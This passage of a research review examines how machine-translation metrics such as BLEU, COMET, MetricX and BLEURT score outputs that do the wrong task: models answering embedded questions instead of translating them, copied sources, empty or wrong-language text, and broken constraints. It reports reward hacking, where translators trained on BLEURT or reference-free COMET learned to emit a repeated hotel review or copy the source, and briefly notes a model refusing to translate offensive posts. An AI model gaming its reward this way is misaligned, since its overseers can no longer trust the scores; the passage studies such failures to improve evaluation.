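| System | BLEU | chrF++ | Labeled answer | Ends in question mark | Closer to translation than to answers, by BLEU |
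|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.5 | 42.9 | 79% | 67% | 39% |
| IKUN | 25.4 | 53.4 | 6% | 99% | 90% |
| IOL_Research | 33.5 | 55.8 | 54% | 97% | 66% |
| ONLINE-B | 33.5 | 68.9 | 19% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Claude 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

GPT-4 scored one point higher than IKUN on BLEU, although the classifier labeled 79% of GPT-4's outputs as answers rather than translations, compared with only 6% of IKUN's. Someone choosing between the two on BLEU alone would pick the model that usually did the wrong task.

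The 79% figure is too uncertain to rely on. Since 67% of GPT-4's outputs ended in a question mark, at least 46% must have ended in one and also been labeled as answers. Answers rarely end that way, so one of the two detectors was often wrong. But GPT-4 failed far more often than IKUN by every detector, even though GPT-4 has a slightly higher BLEU score. By the question-mark count, GPT-4 failed on 33% of the inputs and IKUN on 1%. In the similarity contest, they failed on 61% and 10%.

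Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 scored higher on BLEU when it did translate. On plain questions translated into Russian, it scored 58.7 and IKUN scored 46.0. The references came from a related OpenAI model, which may have helped GPT-4, though Claude 3 scored higher still at 63.9. With the request added, GPT-4 lost 32 points and IKUN lost 21. BLEU therefore fell further for GPT-4, which answered more often, but only enough to cancel its earlier lead.

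Pooling matches from the whole test set into one BLEU score also helps hide the failures. A system that closely matches the reference translations on some inputs and answers the rest can score the same as one that translates everything but matches the references less closely. Both GPT-4's answers and its remaining translations could have contributed to its 26.5 on Russian, but the figures do not show how much came from each.

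Word overlap does reveal that a model answered a question instead of translating it when the answer is in the wrong language. The classifier labeled every Claude 3 output as an answer, and BLEU fell to nearly zero. Only 0.5% of these outputs were in Russian, compared with 98% of GPT-4's. An answer in Russian can reuse the question's words and so match part of the reference, but an answer in another language shares almost no words with it.

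chrF++ ordered the first two pairs in the table correctly. It put IKUN ten points above GPT-4 and ONLINE-B thirteen above IOL_Research, where BLEU had them level or the wrong way around. The same happened in German. GPT-4 scored 43.8 BLEU with 20% of its outputs labeled as answers, ahead of two other general-purpose models, Aya23 and NVIDIA's NeMo, which both scored 41.1 with no more than 2%. On chrF++, GPT-4 was six to eight points behind them. One likely reason is that chrF++ normally gives recall more weight than precision, so an output that leaves out the translated request loses more. If so, the advantage belongs partly to this test, in which answers were missing a stretch of text that a correct output had to contain. An answer to a plain question has no such gap.

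BLEU reflected the problem better in Spanish. There, 81% of GPT-4's outputs were labeled as answers, about the same share as in Russian, but its BLEU score was only 13.3. IKUN, with 1% labeled as answers, scored 40.2. So BLEU can expose this behavior in one language and miss it in another, even for the same kind of request.

BLEU can also be low when the translations are fine. On plain questions from English into Japanese, Claude 3 had a BLEU score of only 1.9, although the classifier labeled 94% of its outputs as translations and its chrF++ score was 53.5. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so a program that does not split the text properly will find hardly any matching runs. The averages over all language pairs include these low scores, which is another reason to trust comparisons within one pair more.

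Miceli-Barone and Sun averaged their signs of failure into a "successful attack" score, which is less informative than the separate detectors. For the average system, the score was already 0.27 on plain questions with no attack, although the classifier labelled only 6% of outputs as answers, so at least some of the signs must appear in ordinary translations. Adding a direct request raised the score only to 0.29, while the share labelled as answers rose to 27%. For general-purpose models alone, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41, so it does reflect attacks to some extent, but it cannot be read as the proportion that worked.

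### Copying

Llama 2's copied questions scored badly because the source and the reference were in different languages. When both are in the same language, copying can score very well.

Paraphrasing is the clearest case, since the task is to say the same thing in other words. *Polly Want a Cracker* (Mao and Lee, 2019) scores the unchanged input as if it were a paraphrase and compares the results with the best published scores on three data sets.

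| Data set | Best published model, BLEU | Copied input, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| Quora | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| MSCOCO | 44.0 | 19.0 |

On the Twitter data, copying the input unchanged beat the best model by almost 20 points. Even after the researchers removed the first 42% of the input's words, the rest still scored higher than the model. On the Quora questions, copying came within two points of the best model on BLEU and beat it on METEOR, another overlap metric, which also accepts synonyms.

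The earlier papers did not say which sentences they tested on, so Mao and Lee used the full Twitter and Quora data. To check that this did not favor copying, they also drew many random test sets of about the original size. On Twitter, copying never scored below 74, so that result is secure. On Quora, its best score in 1,200 draws was 43.1, just short of the published model, so the two are nearly tied.

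The exception is MSCOCO, a collection of image captions in which researchers treat different captions of the same picture as paraphrases. There, copying the source sentence scored less than half as much as the best model. Different people wrote the captions independently and often mentioned different things, so captions of the same picture tend to match poorly. Turning a copied MSCOCO sentence into its reference took about 70 edits per 100 words, compared with 45 on Quora and 42 on Twitter. Copying got a low BLEU score because the references happened to differ so much from the source, not because BLEU measures whether an output is a copy.

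Summaries fall in between, as they are in the same language as the source but much shorter. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, compares the model's output on CNN and Daily Mail news articles with and without a cue to summarize. GPT-2 had not been trained to summarize. To prompt a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after the article and kept the first three sentences that the model wrote. Without the cue, the model had no indication that anyone wanted a summary and continued from the end of the article.

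| Output | ROUGE-1 F | ROUGE-L F |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained summarizer | 41.2 | 38.3 |
| First three sentences, copied | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Earlier trained summarizer | 31.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-2 with the cue | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Three random sentences, copied | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.6 | 19.5 |

Copying the first three sentences of an article scored within one ROUGE-1 point of the best system and nine points above the earlier trained summarizer. It is debatable whether this counts as doing the wrong task, because news writers put the main facts first, so the opening of an article often works as a summary, and an instruction to summarize does not always forbid reusing sentences. If the instruction asked for a summary in new words, the copy would violate it but still get the same score.

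Three sentences picked at random from an article scored within a point of GPT-2's summaries on ROUGE-1. Those summaries were poor, and tended to focus on the end of the article and confuse details such as how many cars were in a crash. Even so, they were attempts to summarize, unlike the random selection.

Removing the cue lowered GPT-2's ROUGE-1 score by about eight points, so the change of task did affect the score. But the drop was smaller than the ten-point gap between the best summarizer and the earlier one, which both did the right task. A single score of 21.6 could come from a model that continued the article or from one that summarized it badly. Seeing that something is missing requires a second run of the same model with the cue restored.

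Outputs built to exploit the metric score even higher. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) generated strings that were not summaries but scored higher than leading summarizers on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

### One caption for every video

An output can also score points while ignoring its source completely. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, looked for the single sentence that would score highest when used as the caption for every item in a test set. For MSVD, a collection of short videos, that sentence was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6 on BLEU and 59.7 on ROUGE-L. The best captioning model at the time scored 47.9 and 71.5.

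The formulas explain much of this. MSVD has up to 41 reference captions per video, and an n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any of them. A four-word sentence has only one four-word sequence to match. BLEU also bases its brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the output, and 41 captions will often include a short one. Having more references makes the evaluation fairer to correct outputs with unusual wording, but it also makes it easier for a vague sentence to match something.

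The single sentence had another advantage, because the researchers chose it by searching the training captions for the one with the highest BLEU on the test set, which required knowing the test references. Single sentences also scored much lower on other data sets. The best one for MSCOCO, which has five captions per image, was "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", and it scored 9.1 against a strong model's 34.4. In a dialogue data set, answering every message with "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8, while the best model scored only 6.2. That small gap also reflects how poorly BLEU suits conversation, where good replies to the same message may have no words in common.

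CIDEr, an overlap metric for captions that gives less weight to common phrases, was less prone to overrating generic captions. On MSVD, it gave "A man is playing" 0.15 and the best model 0.78. The weakness therefore comes largely from treating all matches as equally important, rather than from comparing words with a reference.

Two further experiments on MSCOCO show that a change's effect on BLEU can differ greatly from its effect on meaning. Caglayan and colleagues took one set of human captions as the output and compared it with the other four. Replacing every "woman" with "man" made captions false but lowered BLEU only from 20.0 to 19.6. Replacing every "a" with a meaningless placeholder lowered it to 9.2, although the captions were still easy to understand. The drop was larger because "a" is far more frequent and each replacement breaks the matching word sequences around it. In the sentence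 about banned films, "No" turns a question into a denial, but BLEU counts it as one unmatched word at the edge of the sentence.

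## Learned metrics: what COMET and its relatives do with outputs they never saw in training

Unlike BLEU, learned metrics compare numerical representations of meaning, so they can score a synonym nearly as high as an exact match and, in principle, give a very low score to an output that turns a question into a denial. In practice, their scores depend on the rated examples they were trained on, almost all of which were attempts to translate.

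### How COMET computes a score

The original *COMET* design (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers. The encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, had learned about many languages by filling in hidden words. It processes the source, the output and the reference separately and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or part of a word. Averaging these gives one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference. Because the same encoder handles every language, a German sentence and its English translation should have similar vectors.

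COMET then compares the vectors position by position and joins the results into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in matching positions, and the bars mean the size of the difference at each position. If the output is identical to the reference, |h − r| is all zeros.

Finally, a smaller network called a regressor turns x into a single score. Training adjusts the regressor and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between this score and the rating a person gave the same translation.

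Suppose the reference is "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and the output is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Nothing in x labels the output as an answer. If the encoder represents questions and statements very differently, |h − r| will be large in some positions, and the regressor could have learned to lower the score when that happens. If the encoder mostly represents the topic, |h − r| will be small.

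Rei and colleagues also built a version without a regressor, which scores an output by its distance d from the other two texts:

f = 2 × d(r, h) × d(s, h) ÷ (d(r, h) + d(s, h)), score = 1 ÷ (1 + f)

This version beat the two regressor models in seven of eight language pairs when translating from English. But if the output is a copy of the source, d(s, h) is zero, so f is zero and the score is a perfect 1, however far the copy is from the reference. The formula rewards closeness to the source without requiring a change of language. The COMET models now in common use have a regressor, so they don't have this exact flaw, although |h − s| is still all zeros for a copy.

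CometKiwi, the reference-free version of COMET, must assess whether two texts in different languages mean the same thing without a reference translation. MetricX, Google's learned metric, can work with or without a reference. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that the metric processes all the texts together as one labeled string instead of encoding them separately. That could help it detect differences in detail, but it learns its scores from human ratings of translations.

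### What the human ratings covered

The original COMET models were trained on three collections: 173,000 translations of technical and life-science sentences, with the amount of editing each needed; 12,000 translated customer-support messages with their errors marked; and data from past WMT competitions. Translation systems produced all the rated outputs, and Zouhar and colleagues note that the training data for such metrics still usually consist of valid machine translations.

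In the human-rated translations used to train COMET and its relatives, an output in the right language and on the right topic is nearly always an attempt to translate the source. Closeness in meaning to the reference is therefore a good guide to the human rating, so the metric learns to depend on it. The data contain few if any outputs that are close in topic but deserve a very low rating because they answer the source instead of translating it. The metric still scores such an output, but its design alone does not determine whether that score will be too high or about right.

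Zouhar and colleagues showed that COMET readily picks up patterns that go with high ratings. They trained a version on translations with the year of the competition added at the front. Average human ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. When they used this version to score the same test translations with different years attached, its average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". The setup is artificial, since real outputs do not carry such labels, but fluency and topic also go with high ratings.

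### Unrelated, empty and wrong-language outputs

The same researchers tested the standard 2022 versions of COMET, whose scores run from 0 to 1, on outputs unlike those in the training data. They replaced translations from a commercial system, ONLINE-A, with empty outputs, well-written sentences from another test set, or those sentences with their words shuffled.

| Output | English to German, with reference | German to English, with reference | English to German, no reference | German to English, no reference |
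|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentences, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |
| Empty output | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |

COMET penalizes unrelated text. Fluent German about something else scored less than half as high as the real translations. Shuffling its words lowered the score further, even though neither version conveyed any of the source's meaning, so fluency alone raises the score a little.

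COMET gave empty outputs an average score of 0.335 for German, although the rating guidelines say a translation that preserves no meaning should get 0. Without a reference, empty outputs in place of English translations averaged 0.537, well above fluent unrelated sentences. They also outscored ONLINE-A's real translation for 8 of 550 German sentences, compared with only one when a reference was provided.

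Zouhar and colleagues then tested translations that kept the meaning but were in the wrong language. ONLINE-A had translated the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so the researchers could submit its Ukrainian output as Russian. These scores all come from the reference-based version of COMET.

| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
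| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

When the output was in Ukrainian instead of the requested Russian, the score fell by only 0.056, to 0.797. The drop was about a seventh of the gap between the scores for a correct translation and an unrelated Russian sentence. The score fell even less when the output was in Russian instead of Ukrainian. A researcher who saw only the 0.797 would probably conclude that the system was slightly worse at translating into Russian.

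Chinese in place of Russian lost about four fifths of that gap, so comparison with a reference can reveal a wrong language when the two languages are far apart. Russian in place of Chinese, however, lost only about half the gap. In every case, a translation into the wrong language scored higher than an unrelated sentence in the right one. That order makes sense for a measure of meaning, but it under-penalizes outputs that preserve the meaning and break the instruction.

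### Scores without a reference

A reference in Russian at least gives the metric a sample of Russian. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give examples of what can happen without a reference. The task is to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee into Chinese. They scored the outputs with MetricX and xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET. MetricX scores are shown here as penalties, so lower is better.

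| Output | xCOMET, out of 100 | MetricX penalty, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | 3.08 |
| Korean translation | 97.90 | 2.36 |
| Chinese translation, given twice with a label in between | 89.97 | 2.91 |
| Chinese translation with an invented addition | 81.06 | 2.05 |

The paper prints a minus sign before 99.19, which looks like a slip.

The English paraphrase is a wrong-task output because the model rewrote the sentence instead of translating it. It got the highest xCOMET score of the four outputs, and both outputs with no Chinese scored higher than the two in Chinese. MetricX ranked the paraphrase last, but only about one point behind the best of the four on a 25-point scale. These examples all come from one sentence and were picked to illustrate a weakness, so they cannot show how common it is. The doubled Chinese translation also gets the names of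 both organizations wrong, which would have lowered its score anyway.

The weakness becomes important when developers use such a metric to train a translator. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found that training on reference-free scores could lead a model to repeat the source in some language directions, which the metric rated as perfect. They had to add checks on word coverage and on the language of the output. An earlier study, *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), used reference-free COMET as the reward and also reported severe wrong-language errors. Because this training pushes a model toward outputs that the metric overrates, these results show that such outputs exist but give little evidence of how often an ordinary system would produce them.

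*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) compared more metrics on a small scale, using 18 Japanese news segments that were to be translated into Chinese. For each segment, the metrics scored one output entirely in English and another that mixed English and Chinese. Both outputs conveyed the full meaning.

| Metric | Uses a reference | All-English scored higher | Mixed text scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
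| CometKiwi | No | 17 | 1 |
| UvA-MT | No | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 16 | 2 |
| Polycand-2 | No | 1 | 17 |
| mr7.2.1 | No | 0 | 18 |
| Each baseline reference-based metric | Yes | 0 | 18 |

The result was nearly guaranteed for the baseline reference-based metrics, which included BLEU, BERTScore and COMET, because the mixed text came partly from the Chinese reference. Polycand-2, a reference-free relative of COMET, also receives two other systems' translations of the same source, which may have given it a similar hint about the language.

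Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that how to score mixed text is debatable, since a reader who knows only Chinese might find both versions useless. But the mixed text at least contains some of the requested language. A split of 17 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger limitation is that the test covers only one language pair, one wrong language and one kind of text, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

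Of these learned metrics, MetricX-25 comes closest to receiving the instruction, because its input includes the names of the source and target languages as well as a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) report in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that they added the language names partly so that the metric would accept untranslated text where appropriate and would not mistake a translation between two dialects for a copy. The names were meant to prevent false alarms, and giving a metric part of the instruction does not mean that it will learn to enforce it.

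### Nonsense and empty strings

Knowles and colleagues also tested metrics on very bad translations, using outputs from a Japanese-to-Chinese translator at different stages of training. Early on it wrote repetitive nonsense, and later its quality was middling. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the worst versions correctly. UvA-MT gave the worst version, whose output was almost entirely unreadable, about the same score as strong competition entries. This comparison is rough, since the metrics scored the early outputs by document and the entries by shorter segments.

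A test of empty strings used 40 items, ten each of punctuation marks, words, phrases and longer segments. When the output was empty but the source was not, UvA-MT gave every item the same very low score. MetricX-25 scored empty outputs around the middle of the range it used for real translations. The prompted language model mr7.2.1 gave most items very low scores but scored some of the longer segments in the top half of its range.

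The researchers then reversed the test by pairing an empty source and reference with an output that contained text, an extreme case of invented content. As it should, mr7.2.1 gave every output the lowest possible score. Polycand-2 and UvA-MT scored longer inventions higher than shorter ones, with some scores reaching the middle of the range. With so few items, these results justify little more than testing a metric before relying on it.

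### One hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) report an extreme failure of a learned metric in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained ordinary translation models, then trained each one further to maximize its score on a particular metric. At each step the model proposed 12 translations of a sentence, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

When an English-to-German model was trained to maximize BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model often wrote the same hotel review instead of translating. The review praised the hotel's location and staff and included the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit". It appeared 689 times among 3,003 test outputs, and a nearly identical review appeared another 386 times, so the two replaced more than a third of the translations.

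BLEURT compares the output only with the reference. It gave the German review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." None of these references is about hotels or written in German.

One cause Yan and colleagues suggest is bias in the training data. The English–German texts used to train the translator contained many hotel reviews, which made it easy for the translator to produce sentences like those in reviews, and BLEURT's training data also drew on translation collections. This explanation is plausible, but they did not confirm it by retraining BLEURT without the reviews.

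The other cause is how some metrics compute their scores. BARTScore, which also failed, rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and that favors text that is easy to generate. A German-to-English model trained to maximize its BARTScore produced "Mallorca!" over and over. UvA-MT also computes its score from a language model's word probabilities, which may be why it rated repetitive nonsense so highly.

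COMET and BERTScore stayed stable in the same experiment, and combining BLEURT with either one also removed the repetition. Zouhar and colleagues cite the study as evidence of universal translations for COMET, but it found them only for BLEURT and BARTScore.

This is good evidence that COMET does not have BLEURT's particular flaw, but weaker evidence about how it scores wrong-task outputs. Yan and colleagues found flaws by looking for cases where one metric rose and the others fell, and they point out that this method would miss a flaw common to all the metrics. The models could also learn only from candidates they proposed themselves, and a model trained purely to translate is unlikely to answer the source text instead of translating it.

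### Adding bad outputs to the training data

One remedy for metrics that fail on unfamiliar outputs is to include such outputs in training, and developers have begun to do this. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) notes that xCOMET's training data included translations in which a phrase or a whole sentence had been replaced with unrelated text.

Juraska and colleagues went further with MetricX-24, creating several kinds of bad output and labeling each with a suitable penalty. For a source about training twice as many students as before, one false translation was "She booked a return flight and went home the next day." They labeled it 25, the worst score on the scale. They then tested how often the metric ranked a good translation above the bad output made for the same source. The two versions in this table differ only in whether training included the artificial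 examples.

| Bad output | Correctly ranked, without artificial examples | Correctly ranked, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51% | 94% |
| Random words | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81% | 99% |
| Part of the translation missing | 69% | 96% |
| Final punctuation missing | 84% | 85% |

Without the artificial examples, the metric ranked an empty output correctly only about half the time, no better than chance. It almost always identified random words but misjudged fluent, unrelated sentences in 19% of cases. Fluency was therefore enough for some bad text to go undetected, even with a reference available.

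Adding examples in the final stage of training fixed most of this, even though each kind made up only about one example in 5,000. The exception was missing punctuation, which hardly improved. Juraska and colleagues suspect that imperfect references made the punctuation examples misleading. The result matters slightly for telling questions from answers, because a question mark is one of the few visible differences between them.

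The larger limitation is that the artificial examples cover only the failures their creators thought to include. They include no refusals, translations into the wrong language, or outputs that answer the source instead of translating it. The sentence about the return flight is obviously wrong because it has nothing to do with students. An answer is about the same things as the source, so learning to reject unrelated text may not help a metric reject an answer. Training on these examples may not even teach a metric to score the included failures reliably. MetricX-25 was trained on the same set, but still gave middling scores to empty outputs in tests by Knowles and colleagues.

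### Answers in place of translations

There appears to be no published test of COMET, xCOMET, MetricX or BERTScore on outputs that answer the source text instead of translating it, although this is the central case for learned metrics.

The closest evidence from real systems is about refusals and added commentary, which worsened some models' MetricX scores in the outputs that Briakou and colleagues examined. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of social media translation, found that Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest COMET scores of three language models, partly because it refused to translate posts it treated as offensive. But a refusal has far less in common with the reference than an answer does.

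Researchers who collected such answers measured them in other ways. None of the detectors that Miceli-Barone and Sun used was a learned metric.

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,000 items in which the text to process is itself a task, such as a math problem that the model must translate, not solve. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, translated 92% of the math problems as instructed, but only 9% of the texts that consisted of a story summary followed by a question. A language model checked each output with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text was in French and whether it was still in multiple-choice format. For the story questions, the researchers also compared lengths, since an answer is far shorter than a translation of the whole passage. They did not report how a standard quality metric would have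 scored the failures.

The neighboring results suggest that "The capital of Australia is Canberra" should score above an unrelated sentence, because it has the right topic and language, but below a good translation, because its meaning differs from the reference's. We can only guess where it would fall between the two, or whether it would score above "What town is the head city from Australia?" A one-word answer such as "Canberra" would probably score lower than a full sentence.

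The test would take little effort. Someone could have COMET score the known answers in Miceli-Barone and Sun's data as if they were translations, along with poor but genuine translations of the same questions, and count how often the answer scores higher.

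## Right task, broken conditions: constraints that quality scores do not register

A translation can be accurate and fluent but still useless to the person who asked for it, for example because it ignores a company's approved terms or breaks the data file around the text. A quality score is less likely to detect these failures than one where the model answers the text instead of translating it, because almost everything else about the output is right.

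Suppose a user asks for a German translation of "Could you please send me the invoice?" with formal address. The English "you" does not mark formality, so only the instruction determines which German form is correct. The table gives BLEU scores for three outputs, first against a reference that uses the formal "Sie" and then against one that uses the informal "du". Each reference is identical to one of the outputs.

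| Output | Follows the instruction | BLEU, formal reference | BLEU, informal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Könnten Sie mir bitte die Rechnung schicken?" | Yes | 100 | 68 |
| "Würden Sie mir bitte die Rechnung zusenden?" | Yes | 54 | 37 |
| "Könntest du mir bitte die Rechnung schicken?" | No | 68 | 100 |

The informal output loses 32 points against the formal reference, so BLEU does register the mistake. But the second output loses 46 points for following the instruction in slightly different words. The output that breaks the instruction gets a perfect score against the informal reference. A reference reflects a condition only if its writer met it, and someone translating for a general test set may have chosen freely between "du" and "Sie". A reference-free metric has no basis for penalizing the mistake, because both forms of address are faithful to the English.

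### A benchmark with checked conditions

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unsuitable references in *IFMTBench*, a benchmark built at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It has 7,344 translation requests covering seven languages; 4,506 requests impose one condition and 2,838 impose several. A language model drafted each item around its conditions, and professional linguists then checked that the reference met all of them.

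Programs check five kinds of pass-or-fail condition: using glossary terms, preserving the structure of formats such as JSON or HTML, keeping separators and placeholders, leaving code untranslated, and keeping the tags around protected text. If the glossary program can't find a required term, a language model decides whether an inflected form should count. Because the model reviews only failures, it can raise a score but not lower it.

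The other two conditions are style and the use of background information. An LLM judge grades them from 0 to 5, and the researchers rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1. The score for an item is then:

score = (product of the pass/fail results) × (mean of the graded results)

If an item has no conditions of one type, that part of the formula equals 1.

Suppose an item requires a glossary term, intact JSON and a formal style. An output scores 1 for using the term, 0 for breaking the JSON and 0.9 for style. The formula gives 1 × 0 × 0.9 = 0, whereas an average would give (1 + 0 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.63. The researchers chose multiplication because a structurally broken translation is unusable however well it matches the requested style.

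The formula penalizes style failures much less than missing glossary terms. Under the judge's scoring guide, a translation that reads like ordinary machine translation instead of following the requested style gets 2 out of 5. If style was the only condition, the item still scores 0.4, while an item whose only condition was a glossary scores 0 for one missing term.

### Equal quality, unequal obedience

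Sun and colleagues tested 15 models and also scored their translations with xCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET that compares each output with the source and the reference. Here are both scores, out of 100, for seven of the models.

| Model | xCOMET, one condition | Conditions score, one condition | xCOMET, several conditions | Conditions score, several conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 92.0 | 69.7 | 84.5 |
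| gemma4 A4B | 83.3 | 83.2 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 85.6 | 91.9 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 80.7 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| gemma4 E2B | 80.2 | 63.7 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 80.2 | 72.6 | 66.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 7.5 |

On items with one condition, gemma4 E2B and Hy-MT2 1.8B are half a point apart on xCOMET but 13 points apart on following conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and gemma4 A4B have almost identical xCOMET scores, but Gemini scores nearly nine points higher on following conditions. On items with several conditions, Hy-MT2 A3B scores five points higher than Gemini on xCOMET but almost nine points lower on following conditions.

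Tencent makes the Hy-MT2 models, so the researchers were partly evaluating their own company's work. Their results for Hy-MT2 therefore warrant caution, but the same gap appears in the comparison between Gemini and gemma4 A4B, which involves no Tencent model.

Sun and colleagues also cite the Qwen3.5 models as evidence that a quality metric is a poor proxy for following instructions. From the 0.8B version to the 4B version, xCOMET rises by 10 points and the conditions score by 32. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores are on different scales. Across all 15 models, xCOMET runs only from 70 to 86, while the conditions score runs from 41 to 92. The improvement from 0.8B to 4B covers 65% of the first range and 62% of the second, so xCOMET rose just as much relative to how much each score varies.

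The paper's "alignment tax" has the same problem. It is the xCOMET score minus the conditions score, and the researchers read a negative value as a sign that a model sometimes gives up fluency to obey the conditions. But zero has no special meaning when the two scores use different scales. Hy-MT2 A3B has a tax of −6.4 but also the highest xCOMET score of any model tested, so it doesn't appear to have given up fluency.

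### What system averages can support

These system-wide averages show that models with equal xCOMET scores can differ greatly in how well they follow conditions, but they don't show how xCOMET scored the outputs that broke those conditions. Perhaps gemma4 E2B translates better than Hy-MT2 1.8B when it follows the condition, and xCOMET scores it lower when it doesn't, so the two effects cancel. GPT-4's BLEU score in Russian may hide a similar cancellation. The paper says that an output with a broken condition can score indistinguishably from a faithful one. This is plausible, but the paper gives no xCOMET scores for individual outputs. Since the checkers label every output, it would be easy to compare the xCOMET scores of outputs that passed and failed on the same item.

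Part of the gap also comes from the scoring rule. A long translation with one wrong glossary term scores zero on whether it followed the conditions, but a metric of overall meaning should deduct only a little.

Across all 15 models, the two scores produce very similar rankings. On items with one condition, their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94. This figure is high partly because larger models tend to do better at everything. Sun and colleagues make the same point about IFEval and IFBench, two general tests of instruction following, so they recalculate those correlations for only the eight models that followed translation conditions best. The paper's introduction gives 0.67 for IFEval and 0.52 for IFBench, while its main text gives 0.65 and 0.55. Correlations calculated from the published scores match those in the main text.

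The same calculation for xCOMET, with both sets of items weighted by size, gives 0.76. Eight models are too few to say that xCOMET is the better predictor. But although xCOMET scores are computed without the instructions, they ranked these models' instruction following about as well as two tests designed to measure it. xCOMET is therefore a reasonable rough guide to which models are more capable overall, but a poor guide to which of two similar models will keep to a glossary.

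One part of the study uses the same translation task and changes only the language of the instructions. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 47 on single conditions when the instructions were in English and 36 when they were in Korean. The average gap between a model's best and worst instruction language was about five points, larger than the corresponding gap in xCOMET. Differences in the source texts cannot explain why one gap is larger, but the different scales of the two measures might.

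### The same models with and without a glossary

Running the same model twice, with and without a condition, gives better evidence. *TermJudge* (2026) did this with four open models that translated language-processing papers and talks from English into French. One prompt asked only for a translation, and the other also supplied the approved French terms for the passage. Without the terms, one model translated "word embedding" literally as "incorporation de mots" instead of using the established term, "plongement lexical".

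Adding the terms raised the share of term occurrences that matched the expected translation from 72% to 79% in the papers and from 68% to 79% in the talks. Scores from CometKiwi, the reference-free metric, hardly changed. The researchers paired each of the four plain runs with each of the four glossary runs, making 16 comparisons per collection. CometKiwi scored the plain run higher in 11 comparisons on the talks and 10 on the papers, with one tie. The run with the highest CometKiwi score in each collection was a plain one. A simple count of approved terms ranked the glossary run higher in every comparison.

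A metric that ignored terminology would score the plain run higher about half the time, so 10 or 11 out of 16 is more a sign that the metrics ignore the glossary than that they penalize its use. The term count's perfect result is less impressive than it seems, because it counts the terms that the second prompt supplied.

The count did much worse against human annotations of errors in biomedical translations. On a measure of agreement about which systems were better, where chance is about 0.59, it scored 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the version, and CometKiwi scored 0.73. The count treats every departure from the expected term as a failure, including acronyms and other variants that human translators use legitimately. *TermJudge* proposes a metric in which a language model judges each departure. That metric scored 0.84.

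However, these human annotations do not show whether a system obeyed a glossary. The researchers compiled the biomedical glossary after the systems had translated the texts, so the annotators were marking bad terminology. If a client requires "ensemble de données" for "dataset", "jeu de données" breaks the instruction even though it is a good translation.

Good terminology and obedience are easiest to tell apart when the required words are arbitrary. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes two tests, one with a proper list of terms and another with translations of words picked at random from the input. Further training made the models use more of the required translations in both tests. CometKiwi scores stayed similar or fell moderately, mainly for the Qwen3 models. Using a prescribed translation for a random ordinary word does not usually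 improve a sentence, so there is no reason to expect a higher quality score.

### How much slang to keep

Tone and style are harder to check than a list of terms, and references often handle them differently. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* examines four collections of translated tweets and forum posts whose human translators followed different guidelines. Translators for RoCS-MT had to tidy up almost everything, including stretched words such as "gooooaaaal" and capitals used for emphasis, while those for PFSMB had to carry most such features into the translation. The two collections agreed on only 5 of the 12 features the researchers compared.

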